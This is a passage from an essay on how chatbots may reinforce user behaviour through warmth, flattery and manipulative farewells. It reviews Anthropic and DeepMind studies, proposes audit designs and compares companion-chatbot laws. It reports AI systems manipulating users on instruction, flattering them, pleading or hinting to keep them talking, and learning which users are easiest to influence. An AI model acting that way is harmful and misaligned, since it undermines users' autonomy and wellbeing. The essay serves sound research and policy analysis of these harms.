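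Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations for those involving false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Most of this concerns what people believed or which decisions they handed over, but the researchers also rated attachment and reliance. Severe attachment appeared in about one in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance in about one in 2,500. In one group of severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, worried about reaching their message limit, and kept returning after saying they would act on their own. Influence through reward would look much like this, but so would the behavior of people in a crisis who have nobody else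 to ask, and many of these users had little other support.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs.

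A company that relies on ratings to detect problems could therefore miss people who never discover they were misled. The low ratings after regretted actions are less informative than they seem, because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret something will rate it badly. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

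Anthropic's own training scores did not reliably identify disempowering replies either. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each and picked the ones that a standard preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way did not change the share that were disempowering by much.

The severity ratings are approximate. Claude's rating was within one level of a human rating in more than 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so this counts "none" and "mild" as agreement, and also "moderate" and "severe". The researchers also looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy. This is a more basic limitation for detecting reward, because reinforcement shows up in how often someone returns, which they couldn't track.

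### Counting manipulative tactics

Experiments can show whether a chatbot's behaviour affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some people discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to steer them towards one option. For one group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

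The researchers measured beliefs and actions separately, and the results differed by subject. On policy, the model changed beliefs and people's willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but not donations. On finance, it changed beliefs and people's willingness to invest a bonus, but not requests to see an adviser. On health, it had some effect on beliefs, partly in the wrong direction, and none on either action. An auditor who measured only beliefs, or only one action, could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

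In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked the model to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Yet the two versions had similar effects on people. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while speaking badly of other groups was associated with more change in beliefs. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Still, the number of manipulative tactics in a transcript seems to be a poor predictor of their effect.

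It could be an even poorer guide to influence through reward. The researchers counted eight tactics, including false promises and false urgency, but not praise or warmth, so a chatbot that kept people talking only through well-timed compliments could have scored zero. They also didn't test companionship.

### Whether users notice

Users often miss manipulation, so asking them about it directly, though simpler, would leave some of it undetected. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation, though a well-timed warning made them less likely to comply. The interviews by Karpas suggest that guilt and coercion are easier to recognise than a hook that arouses curiosity. If so, complaints will mostly concern the crudest tactics, and a company that relies on them might remove pleas to stay but leave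 the curiosity hooks in place.

People can also notice a pattern without objecting to it. The student may realise that the compliments come at bedtime and enjoy them anyway. Auditors should therefore ask people whether they noticed a pattern and, separately, whether they mind it.

### What product data could show

A company can see much more than outside researchers can. When a user says that she is going to bed or sets a time limit, the company can count the messages she sends afterward and check whether she returns within the hour. It should count repeated goodbyes separately, since many people in the experiment on companion apps kept chatting only to leave politely. People also change their minds for good reasons, so the company needs a comparison group, such as users randomly chosen to receive a plain farewell.

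To measure regret, the company could ask a random sample of users the next day whether they are glad they spent the time. Sessions that people enjoyed but later regretted would be a stronger warning than long sessions. But some people may report regret because they feel guilty about any evening they didn't spend working.

The third thing to measure is whether praise depends on what users do:

Contingency = P(warm reply | behaviour) − P(warm reply | no behaviour)

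If 40% of replies are warm after users reveal something personal, but only 15% after other messages, the contingency is 25 percentage points. This alone isn't suspicious, because a personal story often calls for a kind reply. An auditor can get a cleaner comparison by sending the chatbot pairs of messages that differ in one respect. For example, the same account of a bad day could end with "I have to go now" or "I'm free all evening". If the chatbot is consistently warmer in reply to the second version, the difference can't be due to the story.

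This test requires no data about real users. The auditor should repeat it with different conversation histories, because the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues gave harmful advice only to users who seemed susceptible. A large contingency would show that the chatbot offers rewards in a pattern that could reinforce a behaviour, but not that anyone's behaviour had changed.

### An audit of contingent warmth

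To find out whether the pattern affects people, an auditor could recruit 3,000 people learning Spanish and randomly assign each to one of three versions of a chatbot for four weeks. All three versions teach the same lessons and offer the same optional exercises.

- In the contingent version, the chatbot says something warm whenever a person starts an optional exercise.
- In the non-contingent version, each person gets as many warm messages as a randomly chosen partner in the contingent group, but at times unrelated to the exercises.
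- In the neutral version, the chatbot is polite and nothing more.

The warm messages don't mention the exercises or the person's Spanish, so they contain as little information as possible about whether the exercises are useful. The auditor pays people to answer surveys but not to use the chatbot.

Each week, people report how useful they think the exercises are (belief), how much they enjoy them and the chatbot (liking), and how many they plan to do next week (intention). The software counts how many they do (action). After two weeks, the auditor tells a random half of each group what determines when their chatbot sends warm messages. After four weeks, the warm messages stop in every version, and the auditor counts exercises for another six weeks.

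| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The contingent group does more exercises than the non-contingent group, with no difference in belief | Warmth reinforces the exercises |
| The contingent group does more and also considers the exercises more useful | People may be treating warmth as a recommendation |
| The two warm groups do equally many, and more than the neutral group | Warmth makes the chatbot attractive in general, but its timing doesn't matter |
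| The contingent group does more than it planned, without enjoying it more | Wanting may have separated from liking |
| The contingent group's lead disappears after disclosure | The effect depended on what people believed about the warmth, or the warmth stopped being pleasant |
| The lead continues for weeks after the warmth stops | A habit has formed, or people have found another reason to practise |

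If belief doesn't differ, the survey may have measured the wrong belief, so the auditor should also ask people what they expect to happen when they start an exercise.

*Whale You Go Green?* shows that much of this is practical. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 576 Americans to a talking avatar, a text chatbot or no conversation. The avatars included a beluga whale and a likeness of Greta Thunberg. The avatars and the text chatbot had the same facts about packaging, but people in every avatar group chose more sustainable products than people who used the text chatbot. Only the whale also improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. Choices shifted in several groups without a detectable change in attitudes, although participants didn't have to buy what they chose.

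Only 287 of the 576 people returned two months later. If the people who dislike a chatbot are the ones who drop out, those who remain will make it look more appealing than it is. In the Spanish audit, the software could keep counting exercises for people who stopped answering surveys, which would avoid part of this problem.

The audit would also need many participants. If the number of optional exercises people do each month has a standard deviation of eight, an auditor with 1,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one exercise a month. Testing whether disclosure removes an effect of that size would take about four times as many people, because the auditor would have to compare two differences, each based on half the sample. Few outside researchers could afford this, but a popular app could recruit enough volunteers in a day.

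Participants should know beforehand that the chatbot's manner may vary, and learn afterwards exactly what the auditor did. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood.

### False alarms

An audit with many measures is likely to produce a false positive. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and there is no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. The auditor should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing any data, as Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did by registering their study.

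Automated searches for affected users can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations shows someone struggling to stop, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. That may be accurate enough for estimating trends, if researchers correct for the errors, but not for telling individual users that they have a problem or cutting off their access.

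An alarm can also correctly detect reinforcement where there is no harm. If warmth gets the student to do ten more exercises and she is happy about it the next month, it has reinforced her behaviour in a way she endorses. Auditors who find reinforcement should therefore ask what people lose through the behaviour and whether they want to continue it.

### Privacy and access to data

Studying each conversation separately helps protect users' privacy, but detecting reinforcement requires linking a person's conversations over weeks. Anthropic suggests that studying user-level patterns could help it develop better safeguards. The linked records would be sensitive, and a company could use a list of people who find it hard to stop using its AI to keep them using it, just as easily as to protect them.

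Much of the analysis doesn't require anyone to read a conversation. For the Spanish audit, the auditor needs to know which version each volunteer had, when the warm messages arrived and when the person started an exercise. The company could run the auditor's code on its own computers and release only totals for each group. Measuring regret or stated wishes to stop is more intrusive, because a person or a model has to interpret what users wrote.

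Outsiders also need to know which system they are testing. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the chatbots people use, because companies add private standing instructions. A model that behaves well in a benchmark may behave differently in an app that instructs it to keep conversations going. An auditor would need those instructions, a record of when they changed, and some way to confirm that ordinary users got the same version.

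Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots. The results would be easier to trust if an outside auditor chose the sample and checked some of the ratings, with the users' permission.

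## Limits in law and product design

California legislators tried to restrict unpredictable rewards from chatbots before researchers had measured what such rewards do to users. In early 2025, State Senator Steve Padilla proposed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. The version of 28 March, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Companies would also have had to take such steps to keep the chatbot from urging people to engage with it more, use it more or reply more often.

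The bill's wording on unpredictable rewards describes a variable-ratio schedule and its time-based equivalent. But the bill didn't define a reward, and any language model's replies vary in how funny or perceptive they are, so the wording could have applied to almost every companion chatbot. The wording on engagement was even broader. A chatbot that advises the Spanish student to practise every day is encouraging increased usage, even if the advice is good.

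Legislators seem to have had something narrower in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) cites unprompted messages such as "I miss you", which some chatbots send when a user goes inactive. These messages may arrive unpredictably, but the committee's analysts described them as a way to make users feel guilty, which is closer to pressure than to reward.

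### The clause California dropped

The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the clause. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025), it argued that other digital products had long used variable rewards to increase engagement, often harming mental health and undermining informed consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties organisation, argued that the clause restricted speech. It also doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what all users, especially adults, could experience.

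Neither the paediatricians nor the EFF had much direct evidence. The paediatricians were reasoning from other products, and even for slot machines it is unclear how much any single feature keeps people playing. The EFF was right that nobody had established how common chatbot addiction was, but that is also a reason to measure it.

An industry coalition led by TechNet also opposed the bill, but the objections that the two Assembly committees quoted were about other parts of it. The coalition wanted a narrower definition of a companion chatbot, fewer notices and audits, and no private lawsuits.

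The clause was still in the bill in July 2025. Amendments on 4 September removed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 13 October. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), differs from the July version in several ways.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use | Reasonable steps to prevent both | No rule |
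| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For everyone if a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors |
| Reminder to take a break | None | Every three hours, for known minors |
| Protocol for users who mention suicide | Required | Required |
| Independent audits | Required | None |
| Damages for injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same |

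Most of the remaining limits work by changing what users believe. For example, a notice that the chatbot is artificial can correct a user who thought it was human, but it doesn't change how rewarding the conversation is or when the rewards arrive.

The removal of the reward clause drew little comment. The summary of the amendments in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) lists narrower requirements, new exemptions, the loss of the audits and a later start date, but not the clause's removal. The same document still quotes the EFF's objection to the clause. Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California withdrew the group's support because of the amendments. Haworth's *SB 243* (2025) gives four reasons, including the lost audits and the weaker notices, but doesn't list the removal of the reward clause among them. The paediatricians also withdrew their support,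 according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

CalMatters (2025) reported that Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media turned instead to another bill, AB 1064. It would have banned companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on a new bill the next year.

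### Oregon brings the idea back

Oregon revived the restriction on rewards within months, but only for minors. It enacted SB 1546 on 31 March 2026, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent an AI companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations" to a minor "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior" or maximising the time the minor spends with it. The first draft, the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546*, prohibited such rewards outright.

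Oregon's clause applies to rewards delivered "either on a variable schedule or otherwise". This improves on California's wording, because the rewards chatbot users describe are often reliable. Oregon's clause could cover Replika's experience points and daily streaks as well as a companion's constant compliments.

The word "purpose" could make the clause both too broad and too narrow. A chatbot that praises a child for finishing her homework is rewarding her to reinforce behaviour, so the clause might cover good teaching if the chatbot counts as an AI companion. It might also miss a chatbot that learned to flatter people from their ratings without anyone intending it. A plaintiff would have an easier case against a company that had deliberately selected replies to keep users talking, as Chai did.

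Only users can enforce Oregon's law. According to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, they can claim $1,000 per violation if they show a loss of money or property or another "injury in fact". California's SB 243 has a similar requirement, which the Judiciary Committee's analysts took to mean a concrete harm, such as a worsened mental health condition. A teenager who regrets the hours she spent on an app would probably struggle to meet that requirement.

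### Manipulation in Washington, flattery in California

A week before Oregon, Washington enacted *ESHB 2225*, which requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". This applies if the company knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* mentions two of the law's examples: building romantic bonds and asking for gifts or purchases that are supposedly necessary to maintain the relationship.

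This wording fits a companion that pleads not to be abandoned, but it fits less well with the most effective tactic in the goodbye experiment, hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say. The hint worked mainly through curiosity, so a company could argue that it prolongs a conversation but not an emotional relationship.

Washington treats violations of its AI companion law as unfair or deceptive acts under its Consumer Protection Act. Private plaintiffs can seek actual damages, which a court may triple, but not a fixed sum per violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). They must show an injury to their business or property, so distress alone is unlikely to be enough.

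California followed SB 243 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. The new law begins to take effect in January 2027, and most of its duties apply from July 2027. It replaces SB 243's rules for known minors with much more detailed ones, which apply to any company that lets children use its companion chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how a company markets it.

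The law doesn't bring back the clause on unpredictable rewards. It deals with particular behaviours instead. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child, among other things:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
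- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

The first item would cover many of the replies in the audit of companion apps, including "You're leaving already?" if it discourages a child from taking a break. The rule on flattery would not cover a chatbot that truthfully praises a student's use of the past tense whenever she is about to go to bed, because each compliment is proportionate and only the timing is suspicious.

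Companies must also turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit covers all the chatbots a company controls, but a child who reaches it can open another company's app.

Independent auditors will have to check compliance every two years, starting by January 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably applies to several specialised companion apps, which used manipulative goodbyes most often, but not to the largest general-purpose companies.

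Other states have passed narrower laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Idaho and Nebraska among states that enacted rules this year and notes that most such legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

In December 2025, the attorneys general of more than 40 US states and territories also put pressure on OpenAI, Replika and other AI companies by writing to them directly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) reports that they described human-like design and the manipulation of users to increase retention as "dark patterns" that impair people's autonomy.

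### Europe and China

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and protects people of any age. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

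A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but does not require a manipulative technique. One example in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices is a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards in order to encourage compulsive play.

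Article 5 covers practices that have the effect of distorting behaviour, so regulators don't have to prove that a company intended it. This makes it better suited than Oregon's clause to habits that a chatbot learned in training. But the requirement of significant harm is hard to meet. In Kirk's trial, a month with a warm chatbot made people more attached to it but did not measurably damage their health on average, so a regulator would need evidence about the people most affected.

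The EU is also working on a Digital Fairness Act. The Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered dark patterns and addictive design, so the act could apply to chatbots whose effects fall short of significant harm.

China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Under the draft, companies may not design services with the goal of replacing users' social contacts or inducing dependence. They must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services that offer emotional companionship must provide an easy way to leave and may not obstruct users who want to. This last rule covers chatbots that manipulate users into staying when they try to say goodbye. It protects adults as well as children, which none of the American clauses on manipulation or reward does by default. Regulators would enforce the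 rules and could order a company to correct a problem or suspend its service.

| Law | Whom the main limits on chatbot behaviour protect | Who can enforce them | What they must show about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon SB 1546 | Minors | Users | Loss of money or property, or another injury in fact |
| Washington HB 2225 | Minors | The attorney general and private plaintiffs | For private plaintiffs, injury to business or property |
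| California SB 1119 | Children, or all users if the company doesn't determine ages | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Nothing for prosecutors, actual harm for children |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Public authorities | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

The penalties also differ widely. California's prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who sues over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. A breach of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

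### Farewells, reminders and limits

Companies could make many of these changes without waiting for a law. The simplest is to have the chatbot give a neutral farewell. In the goodbye experiment, people who received one left much sooner than those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Part of the difference may come from politeness, but the message still delays people who want to leave.

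Companies have little commercial reason to give up the hint, because people who read about it were no more inclined to leave the app. A rule could therefore make a difference. Compliance would also be easy to check, since an auditor can send a chatbot hundreds of goodbyes and count the replies meant to prolong the conversation.

The case for break reminders, a popular requirement, is weaker. Washington requires companies to remind adults every three hours, and minors every hour, that they are talking to a machine, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The Assembly's privacy committee cited an estimate that Character.AI users spend about two hours a day on the app, and an adult who used it for that long would never see a three-hour reminder.

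The content of these reminders may not help much either. If nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI, as Michal Luria told Karpas, repeating it tells them nothing new. A reminder of the time might work better because people lose track of it. The closest evidence is from gambling, where British companies had to display how long people had played. Long sessions of online slots became only slightly less common, and other new rules took effect at the same time. Companies could test reminders on chatbots by showing them to a random half of users and comparing how many in each half stop within ten minutes.

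The evidence for usage limits is better, at least when people choose them. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who could limit their own future screen time used social media substantially less. Under Adam's Law, however, the state sets the limits and only a parent can change them. A child who doesn't want the limit has a reason to get around it, whereas the adults in the experiment already wanted to cut their screen time.

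### Cooler chatbots and warnings

Making chatbots less human-like by default should reduce attachment, judging by Kirk's trial. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, slightly above the level of a typical 2025 model, so even a small reduction from that level might help.

In the trial, people who said goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot were more likely to feel worse afterwards than those who said goodbye to any other version. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, so the default in Adam's Law that turns memory off may not make children much less attached. However, the participants were adults and the trial lasted only a month. Memory may also have other risks. Williams and colleagues showed in simulations that a chatbot that remembers its users can learn which of them are easiest to influence.

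Warnings are the mildest measure. The newest version of the goodbye research and the research on warnings cited by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn both suggest that people resist manipulation better when they know what is happening. Warnings may be less effective against rewards that people recognise and enjoy, like the compliments at bedtime.

Companies can also change what they train chatbots to do. A company that still judges its models by how often users return would have a reason to weaken each of these measures in its next update.

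### Free speech and adult choice

In the United States, the main legal obstacle is the First Amendment. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis, courts treat a rule as based on content if officials have to examine what a message conveys to decide whether it breaks the rule. Such a rule faces strict scrutiny and survives only if it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling government purpose. A rule that doesn't depend on content faces a more lenient test.

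A limit on session length or push notifications has a fair chance of counting as content-neutral. A ban on excessive flattery is unlikely to, because someone has to read the compliment and decide whether the user deserved it. SB 243's clause could have been judged either content-neutral or content-based. An official could check when an app hands out virtual gems without reading a conversation, but would have to read it to tell when the app's replies are rewarding.

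Notices are even safer legally. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysts expected courts to accept a required notice that a chatbot isn't human, because courts are more lenient about requirements to disclose accurate, uncontroversial facts. American law may therefore make it easier to correct what people believe about a chatbot than to restrict how it rewards them. The record doesn't establish that California kept the notices and dropped the reward clause for this reason, but the outcome fits that explanation.

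The EFF's second objection was about adults who might want a chatbot that rewards them unpredictably. People are free to read thrillers and play games for their unpredictable rewards. The 2026 American laws largely avoid this objection by applying their strictest rules only to minors, which leaves adults with fewer protections. A law could help adults without overriding their choices by requiring companies to offer limits that users can set for themselves or ignore.

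Protecting only minors creates a privacy problem, because companies have to find out who is a minor. When a device can't supply the user's age, California's proposed standards permit facial analysis and identity documents, but the user's own statement isn't enough. Adam's Law lets companies avoid these checks by giving everyone the children's protections, but adults would then have to prove their age to change the time limits.

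### Vague rules and lost comfort

Companies complain that they can't tell what such laws prohibit. TechNet's coalition asked whether a chatbot that conducts practice job interviews meets "a user's social needs", which is part of California's definition of a companion chatbot. The privacy committee's analysts gave a sensible answer that isn't in the law. They said social needs refer to belonging, as in friendship, romance and family, and that a mock interview wouldn't typically count.

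Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* recommends "clear, objective requirements on concrete product features". Limits on notifications and session length fit that description, but a company can comply with every listed rule and find another way to hold people's attention. Game companies and players found many ways around Belgium's ban on loot boxes. A general ban on manipulation is harder to evade, but companies won't know exactly what it covers until courts have decided some cases. Adam's Law uses both kinds of rule, which seems reasonable while nobody knows which chatbot behaviours matter most.

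The other serious concern is that limits could deprive people of comfort. IAPP describes chatbot bills as seeking to "regulate loneliness", and a lonely teenager may have nobody else to talk to at night. Kirk's trial found no lasting benefit to emotional health from a warmer chatbot, which suggests that most people would lose little if chatbots were less warm. The evidence is weaker for isolated people because the trial did not specifically recruit them.

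Adam's Law could cause a more abrupt loss. A company that keeps children off its chatbot avoids nearly all of the law's duties, but must still check ages and publish a description of those checks. Some companies may decide that this is cheaper than assessments, audits and parental controls. A 15-year-old who has talked to the same companion for a year would then lose it overnight, and the law doesn't require the company to let her say goodbye.
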